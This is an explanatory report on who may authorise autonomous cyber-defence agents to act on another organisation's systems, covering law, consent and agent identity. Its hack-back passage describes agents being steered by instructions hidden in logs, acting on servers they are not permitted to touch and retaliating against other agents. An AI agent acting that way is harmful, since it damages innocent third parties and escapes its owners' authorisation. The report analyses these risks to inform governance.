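# Accountability and control of autonomous cyber-defence agents that work across organisations

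## What are autonomous defensive agents, and what changes when they work across organisations?

An autonomous defensive agent is an AI system that detects cyber attacks and then chooses and carries out responses without a human approving each step. Typical responses include blocking an internet address, isolating a computer (cutting it off from the network) and restoring a damaged machine to an earlier state. Organisations want these agents mainly for their speed, because a security team that must find someone to approve every countermeasure may act too late. Attackers now use AI agents too. According to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, which draws on reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, these agents scan exposed systems, test stolen logins and adapt to resistance, sometimes within minutes.

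An agent that works only inside its own organisation raises questions of reliability and supervision. But attacks often spread through suppliers and shared services, and the organisation that first notices an attack may not own the machine it comes from. If agents from different organisations warn one another, ask one another to act or act on one another's systems, no single organisation controls all the agents involved. Someone has to decide who may authorise an action, how an agent proves whom it acts for, what data it may share and who is responsible for the damage if the agent is wrong.

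### Agents and older security automation

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, defines an agent as software that resides on one or more computing devices, perceives its environment, and plans and executes purposeful actions to achieve its goals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, covers only agents based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. It defines an agent by a loop in which the LLM plans how to make progress on a task, and surrounding software turns the plan into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Kott's wider definition is more useful here because many research agents in cyber defence use no language model.

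Security teams automated their responses long before autonomous agents appeared. They usually use playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps that software runs when a given condition occurs. For example, if one account logs in from two countries within an hour, the software locks the account and opens a ticket for an analyst. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks against copies of them, distinguishes this scripted automation, which involves no reasoning at run time, from three more adaptive kinds: agents that plan from a model of the network, agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and agents built on LLMs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difference in monitoring. Classical monitoring tests alerts against fixed thresholds, whereas an agent can remember earlier events, extend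 its search to related users and machines, and fetch more logs when a first alert seems to warrant it.

Agents differ from playbooks in accountability because whoever writes a playbook approves each step, while an agent's owner approves a goal, a set of tools and some limits. The agent works out the particular sequence of steps only during the attack. If it locks forty staff accounts on a Saturday night, that may be a step nobody had considered. Lazer and colleagues rate the autonomy of AI systems from 0 to 4. Systems at level 2 use tools according to preset logic, those at level 3 plan and act with little oversight, and those at level 4 also learn continuously, which makes them hard to audit.

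Playbooks and agents overlap. Kott points out that ordinary security tools already stop suspicious connections and quarantine malware, and that an agent may have to use simple condition-and-action rules when time is short. The same product can therefore switch between behaving as a playbook and behaving as an agent.

### The five functions of a defensive agent

Suppose a hospital buys its billing service from an outside company. One night the hospital's agent detects logins to hospital accounts with stolen passwords, coming from a server that belongs to the billing company. An attacker has probably taken over the server, but the agent cannot confirm this from the hospital's side.

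A design from military research sets out what an agent needs in order to deal with such a situation. It grew out of a NATO project that ran from 2016 to 2020. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, report on the project's workshop in Prague in October 2017, where participants discussed agents that would patrol a friendly network and react far faster than people can. The resulting design is the reference architecture for the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, which Kott calls "a doer, not merely a watcher". It has five functions:

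- Sensing and world state identification. The agent gathers data, such as network traffic and event logs, and compares the current state of its surroundings with patterns it has learned. A problem pattern, here the run of logins with stolen passwords, triggers planning.
- Planning and action selection. A planner draws up one or more plans from a stock of possible responses. A selector then tests them against the agent's goals and constraints, strikes out what does not fit and adds precautions. The hospital's agent might plan to lock the affected accounts and block the supplier's server at the hospital's firewall.
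- Collaboration and negotiation. When the agent cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion alone, it exchanges information with other agents or with a central command post, and they negotiate a joint result.
- Action execution. The agent carries out the plan in order, monitors whether each step has finished and what it has changed, and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong.
- Learning and knowledge improvement. The agent compares what it achieved with its goals and updates its stored knowledge. Its response to the same logins next month may differ from tonight's.

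Kott's case for autonomy starts with a vehicle or other platform on which malware has cut or faked the link to a remote monitoring centre. No expert is on board, so the platform's own software must respond. This part of the argument is weaker for a hospital, which is seldom so isolated. His other two reasons, the shortage of cyber experts and the speed of attacks, also apply to hospitals.

Of the five functions, only collaboration extends beyond the agent's own machine. Kott gives the example of an agent that needs another agent to terminate a connection or send it software. He describes these other agents as "friendly", which in an armed force generally means they serve the same side under a common command. A hospital and its supplier are friendly too, but each has its own managers, customers and lawyers, and the five functions do not specify which organisation decides.

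Kott limits destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, in a way that is directly relevant to the hospital. Rules of engagement must govern these actions, and the agent may take them only on the computer where it resides. He concedes that the agent may still break a friendly computer or corrupt important data, and users have to weigh that risk against the losses from doing nothing.

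### Three ways to deal with the supplier's server

The hospital can block the server at its own firewall without asking anyone. This protects the hospital, but the attacker still controls the server, which may also serve other hospitals. The hospital's agent has three options for dealing with the server itself, each of which requires more from the two organisations than the last.

The hospital's agent can send the supplier a warning. The supplier then decides what to do, so the hospital needs no authority over the supplier's server. The supplier does need to know that the warning is genuine, because a forged one could trick it into shutting down its own service. A useful warning also contains threat indicators, which are data that point to an attack, such as the server's address, the times of the logins and perhaps the account names. Some of these may be personal data because they relate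 to identifiable staff. If the warning is mistaken, an analyst at the supplier loses an afternoon investigating it, which leaves little to dispute.

The hospital's agent can ask the supplier's agent to isolate the server. A message from outside can then interrupt a service, so someone at the supplier must have decided beforehand which outsiders may request isolation and for which machines. The supplier's agent needs proof that the request comes from the hospital's agent and that the hospital allows its agent to make such requests. It will probably also need evidence of the attack, which means more data passes between the organisations. If isolating the server stops other clinics from sending invoices for a day and the server proves healthy, the supplier can blame the hospital for the false alarm, and the hospital can blame the supplier for acting on it.

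The agent can act on the supplier's server itself by logging in and stopping programs or closing connections. The supplier is the system owner, the organisation entitled to decide what may be done on that machine, and a working password does not give the hospital the supplier's permission. The hospital may, for example, have an account that was created for exchanging invoices but can also stop programs. Once logged in, the agent might read records of the supplier's other clients or erase traces that investigators need. Any harm would then occur on the supplier's machine through an action that nobody at the supplier chose. Kott's limit would rule out this option for destructive actions.

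### Authentication, credentials, authorisation and delegation

The request to isolate the server depends on several checks that people often treat as one. One is authentication, which confirms that someone or something is who or what it claims to be. The hospital's agent presents a credential, a digital proof such as a certificate or token. The supplier's agent verifies that the credential is genuine, is still valid and belongs to the hospital's agent.

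Authorisation is the decision that an identified agent may take a particular action on a particular resource. The supplier might let the hospital's agent request isolation of the billing server but refuse the same request for its payroll server, even though the agent's credential is valid in both cases.

Delegation means that a person or agent gives part of their authority to another agent. The hospital's head of security cannot review every alert at night, so she authorises the agent to request the isolation of supplier servers that are being used to attack hospital accounts. The agent might then start a second agent to collect login records, with permission only to read the logs. Reid and colleagues say that a new agent's authority should generally be a subset of its parent's. They also warn that, in such chains, an agent tends to assume that a request from another agent was properly authorised.

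No one can delegate authority they do not have. The hospital can authorise its agent to request action on the supplier's server, but only the supplier, as the system owner, can authorise anyone to carry it out.

### Three tiers of governance

The rules an organisation shares with the other side determine which of these checks it can set up alone. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents. The table applies these tiers to the hospital.

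| Tier | Common rules | In the hospital's case | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | One hospital agent detects the logins and another locks the accounts | The hospital |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules, and each runs its own agents | Hospital and supplier have agreed which requests their agents may exchange and how each proves its identity | Each organisation for its own agents; the common framework for what passes between them |
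| Open environments | No common framework and no central authority | The hospital's agent contacts the agent of an unknown hosting company that also appears in the attack | Each organisation for its own agents; anything further depends on voluntary standards and collective action |

Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because an international framework covers both countries. In an open environment, the sensible default is distrust, with each organisation containing and verifying every interaction.

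Risks accumulate from one tier to the next, so the problems of a single organisation's agents remain when a second organisation joins. Testing each agent separately does not remove them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the study, starts from the premise that agents that are individually safe and reliable do not necessarily form a safe and reliable system.

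An organisation can easily misjudge its own tier. Reid and colleagues caution that a system built for a human counterparty changes character once the other side replaces that person with an agent. The hospital may believe that its warnings go to a mailbox read by an employee of the supplier. If the supplier has since connected an agent to the mailbox, the hospital's agent is now dealing with an agent that the hospital does not govern. If neither the billing contract nor any other common framework covers agents, the two agents are closer to the open tier than to the federated one, even if the organisations have a long business relationship.

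### Why one side cannot undo an action alone

Mistakes made inside one organisation can often be repaired. If the hospital's agent isolates a hospital laptop by mistake, hospital staff can reconnect it. But once an agent has committed an action or transferred data to another organisation, the organisation it came from cannot reverse this on its own, a problem Reid and colleagues call cross-boundary irreversibility. It must rely on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the law, all of which move only as fast as people or legal processes allow.

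In one invented example, a company gives its buying agent a limit of $20,000, then notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's side now has a commitment, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

The same holds for the hospital. It can withdraw a mistaken request within seconds, but if the supplier's agent has already isolated the server, the supplier has to reconnect it. Even a quick reconnection does not recover the hours the other clinics lost. Sharing data is even harder to undo. If the hospital's agent attached login records containing patient identifiers to its warning, the hospital can ask the supplier to delete them, but it has no control over what the supplier's agent has already done with them.

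Such errors are harder to catch in time because, by default, neither organisation can inspect the other's agent, its settings or its current state, and each keeps its logs separately. The hospital may not learn that its request was a mistake until someone at the supplier telephones.

### How far deployment has gone

In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted selected companies, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Most used agents for internal work that a person or a program could check, or for narrow customer-facing tasks under strict limits. Deliberate coordination between agents was "rare", even within one organisation, except in coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a task. When agents dealt with other organisations, they often dealt with people there. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with suppliers' human negotiators. These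 are impressions from selected conversations, not survey results, and they concern business agents in general.

The evidence on defensive agents is uneven. Oesch, Austria and colleagues at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". They mainly meant agents based on reinforcement learning, and LLM-based products have since changed the market. Lazer and colleagues name Microsoft Security Copilot among the systems that now help sort phishing reports and respond to incidents. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (2026) lists Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the security teams that use groups of agents to detect, isolate and patch threats. However, that page advertises a report, so it is weak evidence of how much the agents do without approval.

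Buyers seem more cautious than sellers. *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Flashpoint in which almost half of the organisations were using or piloting agentic AI in threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. But security leaders appeared reluctant to give it unrestricted autonomy. Using an agent to gather intelligence is also a much smaller step than letting it isolate a server.

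Research agents still work mostly in test environments. *COHORT* describes most defensive agents as operating in abstract simulators or running reactive playbooks. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) went further by testing agents on a virtualised network with automated attackers and simulated users. The agents had to keep the attacker out of the network's computers while disrupting normal service as little as possible. Agents trained by reinforcement learning defended the network more efficiently overall than agents following hand-written rules, and came closest to human operators. However, no real business depended on the network, and no second organisation had a say in which machines to cut off.

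Moving agents from testing to daily use is also difficult. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott and colleagues, 2026) describes three controlled pilots of groups of LLM agents, one of them in telecommunications security. Prototypes were ready within two weeks and pilot-ready systems within a month, but the models' variable behaviour made moving to production hard. The paper comes largely from a consultancy that builds such systems, which if anything makes the admission more credible.

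Governments are investing in more autonomous defensive agents. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a collaboration that British, American and Canadian defence research bodies formalised in 2024, building on work whose stated goal is fully autonomous cyber defence. The collaboration is between research programmes and does not mean that one country's agents act on another's networks.

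The nearest live example of cooperation between organisations in the study by Reid and colleagues comes from banking. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This resembles the hospital's warning more than its request to isolate a server, and it concerned fraud rather than intrusion. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (2026) proposes that security teams from different organisations share a picture of current threats and respond jointly, but this is a design rather than a deployed system. The examples of cooperation in *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) are established services between organisations, in which response teams exchange intelligence, outside firms test defences and insurers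 set security conditions. The paper treats autonomous decision-making as an open research problem.

A brief search of research papers and news found no documented live case of defensive agents from different organisations working together. Private arrangements may exist, since few security teams have reason to publish theirs. For now, the evidence on how such agents would behave comes from simulations, agents in other lines of business, and people who exchange warnings by hand.

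## Who may authorise a defensive action on another organisation's system?

Owning an agent that can reach the billing company's server does not entitle the hospital to change anything on that server. Computer-misuse laws make it a crime to enter or disrupt a computer without permission from whoever controls it. They apply whether a person types the command or deploys software that chooses it. An agent cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would look at what the people who deployed it intended or knew. If the billing company does not give permission, the hospital must turn to a public authority that has the power to act without that permission.

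### The hospital's agent under US, EU and UK law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation is a separate offence, and damage includes making a system or its data unavailable. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The hospital's agent may read invoices if it has an account for exchanging them. Using that account to open the server's login records is riskier, and using it to stop programs could fall under the damage offence even if the account is technically able to do so.

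Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems sets a common minimum for EU countries, which national criminal codes put into effect. Its offences cover conduct "without right", meaning conduct that is not permitted by the system's owner, another holder of rights in the system, or national law. Countries must punish illegal access at least where the intruder gets past a security measure, so an agent that logs in with a valid account might not commit that offence in some countries. Seriously interrupting a system without right is a separate offence, even if the agent used a valid account.

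The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closest to this report's definition of a system owner. It treats an act on a computer as unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who is. The offence of impairing a computer includes temporary impairment. Causing an act also counts as doing it, so if the hospital's agent sends a message that makes the supplier's agent isolate the server, and the hospital knows that the supplier never agreed to take such requests, the hospital may have caused an unauthorised act without logging in.

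| What the hospital's agent does | Without the supplier's consent | With consent that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the server at the hospital's firewall | Generally lawful, because the firewall is the hospital's | No change |
| Sends a request that makes the supplier's agent isolate the server | Legally risky, particularly in the UK | Lawful if the supplier has agreed to take such requests |
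| Logs in and reads login records | Probably an offence in the US and UK if the account does not extend to those records; in the EU, at least where the agent gets past a security measure | Lawful for the records that the consent covers |
| Logs in and stops programs or isolates the server | Probably an offence in all three | Lawful for the actions that the consent covers |

Good intentions do not give an organisation permission to act on another's system. Some national laws recognise a defence of necessity, which a hospital might plead if patients' lives were at risk, but it would have to make that case after it had acted. A hospital and a supplier in different countries may also have to satisfy both countries' laws.

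### What the 2015 Act permits

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly permits some defensive actions. Its central provision, 6 U.S.C. § 1503 (*Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*), applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides conflicting US statutes but cannot override German or British ones.

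A private body may operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, to protect its own rights or property. It may do so on the system of another organisation outside the federal government only with that organisation's written consent to the measure, and the measure must then protect the consenting organisation's rights or property. If the hospital's agent isolates the supplier's server solely to protect hospital accounts, the action does not fit this wording well, even with signed consent. The two organisations would do better to record that isolation also protects the supplier, as it usually does when an attacker controls the server.

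A private body also needs authorisation and written consent to monitor another organisation's system. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), monitoring includes scanning or acquiring information stored on a system, so an agent that logs in just to look is monitoring. Sending a warning is much easier, because the Act lets private bodies share threat indicators with one another without the consent of the organisation that the warning concerns, though they must first remove certain personal information.

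The same definitions determine how far a defensive measure may go. A defensive measure is any action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. "Suspected" sets a low bar, which suits an agent that has to act on its own systems before it is certain. But a measure doesn't qualify if it destroys another party's system, makes it unusable, gives unauthorised access to it or substantially harms it without that party's consent. Suppose the hospital plants a false patient file that wipes the computer of anyone who steals it. Although the file sits on the hospital's own system, it falls outside the definition because it destroys someone else's machine, which might well be the billing company's.

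Consent must also come from an organisation that is entitled to give it. If the supplier rents its server from a hosting company, its contract might not allow it to give outsiders access. The Act does not change private contracts.

The Act does not mention artificial intelligence. Its definition of a private body includes an "agent thereof", where "agent" has the older legal sense of a representative. An AI agent's action would presumably count as a measure that its owner operates, but this is untested.

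Permission to take a defensive action is separate from protection against lawsuits. Section 1505 of the U.S. Code, *Protection from liability*, bars suits over monitoring and sharing indicators, but it does not mention operating defensive measures. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), lists "implementing protective actions" among the protected activities, which is wider than the text of the section. A hospital that relied on the briefing could overestimate its protection. Section 1505 also creates no duty to act on a warning, so under this Act the supplier may ignore the hospital's message.

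### Lapses and extensions in 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which expired at the end of September 2025. A spending bill of 12 November 2025 revived it until 30 January 2026, according to a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February 2026, extending it to 30 September 2026. The renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* adds that it changed only the end date.

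Congress extended the Act again in a stopgap funding law, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. Trump signed that law on 2 September, which moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. At the start of December, International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported no agreement on the next funding law. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, and the White House had suggested one that would run to 31 March. Earlier stopgaps extended the Act, but that does not guarantee that the next one will.

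A longer renewal has wide support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will accept one only with an amendment against government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House of Representatives put a renewal to 2035 into its version of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that this version would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity. The bill has stalled in the Senate. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that key lawmakers feared the bill might fail for the first time in decades, and that negotiators were considering attaching it to the next stopgap.

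The Congressional Research Service warns that without the Act's explicit permissions, the market in which companies secure one another's systems "may collapse". The effects so far seem milder. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. His remark was about sharing, and mostly about a period when short extensions kept the Act in force, so it does not show what a long lapse would do.

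If there were a lapse, the hospital and its supplier would lose the override of other laws, the antitrust exemption and the protection from lawsuits for later activity. Written consent would still matter, because the system owner's permission also makes access authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which has no expiry date.

### Lawful action without the system owner's consent

Sometimes the system owner does not answer, does not know about the infection or is the attacker. Governments can then act in several ways, and in each the authority comes from a public body.

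In the United States, a judge can authorise the FBI to act remotely on infected computers. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control, from hundreds of US computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. A federal court in Texas had approved the operation. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete it. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the attackers in or search for other malware. It tried to notify the owners afterwards. In an operation announced in January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to remove PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 US computers. It used the malware's built-in self-delete command, which it had tested beforehand. Both operations targeted specific malware with a command that officials had chosen in advance.

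This model does not suit an agent that works out its steps during the attack well, because a judge could not review those steps in advance. The FBI plans to use AI agents under human review, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*, a legal summary of the bureau's September 2026 cyber strategy. The summary lists court-authorised tools for remote disruption as a separate item, and it does not describe agents that choose which computers to enter.

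Japan's active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025, gives a similar power to the police and armed forces. Designated police officers may enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad, and the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act against highly organised foreign attacks. An independent commission must normally approve the operation first, but officers may report to it afterwards when there is no time to ask, which lets them act faster than a warrant requirement would. The law gives no such power to private companies, so a Japanese hospital would still have to report the billing server and wait for the authorities to act.

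Companies can also ask a civil court for authority to act. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) notes that from 2011 onwards Microsoft used civil litigation to disrupt botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Microsoft did much of the work itself, with the court's authority.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, directs the government to let vetted US companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The companies act under contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million. One official from each department must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before it begins. The officials may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people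 or to amount to a use of force under international law.

The programme does not let a victim strike back on its own authority. The memorandum leaves the anti-hacking laws unchanged (KMUW, *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, 2026). A hospital could give threat data to a participating company, which could then propose an operation. But the programme would not help the hospital with a US supplier's system. If a company finds that it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the United States or under a US person's control, it must stop, limit its use of what it has collected and notify the government. In mid-October, officials had yet to settle how companies would be paid and protected (DiMolfetta, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, 2026).

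### Should victims be allowed to act outside their own networks?

The memorandum revived an old argument about "hacking back", in which a victim enters or disrupts the attacker's systems. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that the ban frustrates businesses because the private sector holds and must defend most of the world's online infrastructure, but the law restricts the tools it may use.

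Supporters of a wider right point to speed and the limits of the police. An attacker can move on within minutes, while an investigator needs time to open a case, find the machine and obtain a warrant. The nine PlugX warrants alone covered months. The White House argues that companies offer scale, speed and capacity that the government has underused. Some in Congress have wanted to go further than the memorandum. A 2019 bill that never became law, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they left their own networks to identify an attacker or interrupt an attack, provided they notified the FBI first. It would also have limited what a victim could do on an intermediary computer, one that an attacker uses but does not own, like the billing server.

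Opponents start with mistaken attribution, or blaming the wrong party. Attackers routinely work through other people's machines, so the address in a log may identify another victim. Fair Observer's opinion article *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* argues that attribution is still too unreliable for companies to take on this role. Even action against the right target can harm bystanders. IR Global cites Microsoft's 2013 action against the Citadel botnet, which drew criticism for collateral damage to innocent third parties. Microsoft had lawyers, experts and time to prepare, so there is little reason to expect a quick response to be more precise.

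Escalation is also a risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the memorandum's definition of a target can include criminal groups that receive state support, as long as no clear intelligence shows that they belong to a foreign government or act wholly under its direction. A company that disrupts such a group could therefore end up in a dispute with the state that supports it. Financial risk may deter companies more than principle does. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* finds no protection in the memorandum from civil suits over collateral damage, and Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at the most capable companies will accept such poorly defined risks.

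Using agents changes the relative strength of the arguments for and against hacking back. There is no public record of a defensive agent hacking back, so the reasoning below is based on how agents and these laws work.

Agents strengthen the argument from speed because they can act within seconds, but the hospital gets most of that benefit by locking its own accounts and blocking the server. Acting on the server itself would mainly protect the attacker's other victims and provide some evidence. Requiring an official to approve each operation would also remove much of the speed advantage. Agents might still help with scale by preparing many proposals for officials to review, and the memorandum encourages automation of parts of the programme. Police forces could use agents in the same way, which weakens the claim that only private action can make up for a shortage of investigators.

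The objections are stronger when an agent, rather than a person, decides whether to act. An agent may know only that stolen passwords arrived from a certain address. A human investigator with the same log would probably phone the billing company, but an agent with permission to act might do so without checking first. An attacker who knew this could route an attack through a competitor's server so that the hospital's agent would damage it. The attacker could also hide instructions in the logs that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. One faulty rule could lead an agent to make the same mistake on fifty servers before anyone noticed. If the billing company also has an agent, that agent may treat the hospital's entry as a new attack and retaliate, even though both organisations are victims.

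A general right for agents to act outside their owners' networks therefore looks hard to justify at present. The strongest argument for such a right involves attacks that run through a stranger's server, where there is no prior agreement, but the agent also has the least information there about whom it might harm. Organisations that already do business together can consent to defensive actions in advance, which can provide much of the same speed without a change in the law.

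### What a usable written consent must specify

A sentence in the billing contract that allows the hospital to "take reasonable security measures" might satisfy a person who can telephone and ask what it covers. An agent would have to interpret it alone at three in the morning. Someone entitled to decide for the supplier should sign a more exact consent, and the hospital should translate its terms into permissions that software can check. The consent needs to settle at least these points:

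- **Systems.** It names the billing server by a stable identifier and states what is off limits, such as the payroll server, the backups and other clients' records. If a hosting company owns the machine, the supplier first confirms that it may grant this access.
- **Actions.** It lists what the agent may do, for example end sessions that use stolen hospital accounts and disconnect the server from the network for up to two hours. Deleting files, installing software and copying records stay forbidden unless the supplier adds them. It also states what evidence the agent needs before it acts, and whether it may act directly or only send a request to the supplier's agent.
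- **Hours.** The supplier might allow isolation at night, when none of its own staff are on duty, but exclude the night of the monthly invoice run. The consent gives a time zone and an end date.
- **Contact person.** Each organisation names someone with the power to decide, and a deputy, whom the other can reach during the permitted hours. The agent notifies the supplier's contact as soon as it acts.
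- **Withdrawal.** The supplier can end the consent at any time through a stated channel, and the document fixes the moment at which withdrawal takes effect.

An agent may hold a stored copy of a permission that has since been withdrawn. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US federal appeals court held that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it continued after receiving a letter telling it to stop, even though Facebook users had agreed to its access. A supplier's email withdrawing consent could likewise make the hospital's further access unauthorised, even if nobody has updated the agent. The consent should also cover what happens if it is withdrawn while the server is isolated. The simplest rule is that the agent takes no further step on the server, hands over a record of its changes and leaves the supplier to reconnect the server.

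## How does an agent prove which organisation it acts for?

A precise written consent is of little use if the supplier's agent cannot tell the hospital's requests from forged ones. The hospital's agent therefore needs an agent identity, a unique identifier that links it to the hospital and that other organisations can verify.

Many agents have no identity of their own. People often let an agent use their login, and developers often give it a key that several programs share. In September 2026 Amazon blocked a shopping agent made by Meta, and the dispute shows why a borrowed login fails between organisations. Cyber-defence agents that use borrowed logins have the same problem.

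### Why a borrowed login or a shared key fails

On 8 September Meta launched Muse, an agent that fills in forms, sends emails and shops on its user's behalf. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from the assistant, then blocked Muse less than two weeks after the launch, citing security, privacy and transparency. Customers who tried to shop through Muse saw a warning about an "unauthorized AI agent", according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*.

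Amazon's terms require agents to include a text snippet in their HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website. Meta's Muse agent did not include one. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* quotes Amazon's objection to an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Meta says passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever Muse sends online.

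These safeguards limit who can read the password, but they do not help Amazon work out who is using the account. Amazon receives the same proof whether the customer logs in or Muse logs in as the customer, so it cannot tell from the login whether a person or an agent is acting, whose agent it is, or what the customer asked it to do. Amazon's text snippet is only a small improvement, because any program can copy the text and any agent can leave it out. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares the snippet to "asking someone to state their name at an unmonitored door". Amazon eventually recognised Muse by its traffic patterns, a method the article calls expensive and brittle.

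Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it runs its own shopping agents and wants to keep its direct relationship with customers. The law has not settled the matter. In an earlier dispute, a court dismissed Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity but did not stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. In September, Amazon and Meta were still in talks.

The hospital would face the same difficulty if its agent used an employee's account on the billing company's customer portal. The company's records would show the employee's name whether she, the agent or a thief had logged in, and the company could not block the agent without locking her out. A password is also a particularly poor way to prove that a warning about the attack on the hospital is genuine, because that attack uses stolen passwords.

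Shared keys have similar faults. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an API key, a fixed string that lets one program use another's service, does not prove identity because anyone who obtains it can use it. A bearer token, a digital pass that works for whoever presents it, has the same weakness. People often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the hospital's backup software and its defensive agent share a key, the supplier cannot tell which sent a request, and cancelling the key cuts off both.

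NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a leak. A technique called DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

### What each identity method proves

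Most of the better methods rely on a pair of linked keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Only the private key can produce the agent's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it, so the supplier never holds a secret that an attacker could steal and reuse. A key pair does not show who owns it, so someone has to vouch for the owner. The methods differ mainly in who vouches and what they check first.

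A **certificate** is a file that links a public key to a name and gives an expiry date. A certificate authority, which may be a department of the hospital or an outside company, checks who is asking for the certificate and then signs it. When the hospital's agent sends a signed request, the supplier's agent checks the authority's signature, the expiry date and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. It also checks that the signature on the request matches the key in the certificate. If every check passes, the sender holds the named agent's private key, but the sender could be a thief who copied it. The name is also only as reliable as the authority's checks. Many website certificates show only that the applicant controlled an internet domain, and a fraudster can register a domain that looks like the hospital's.

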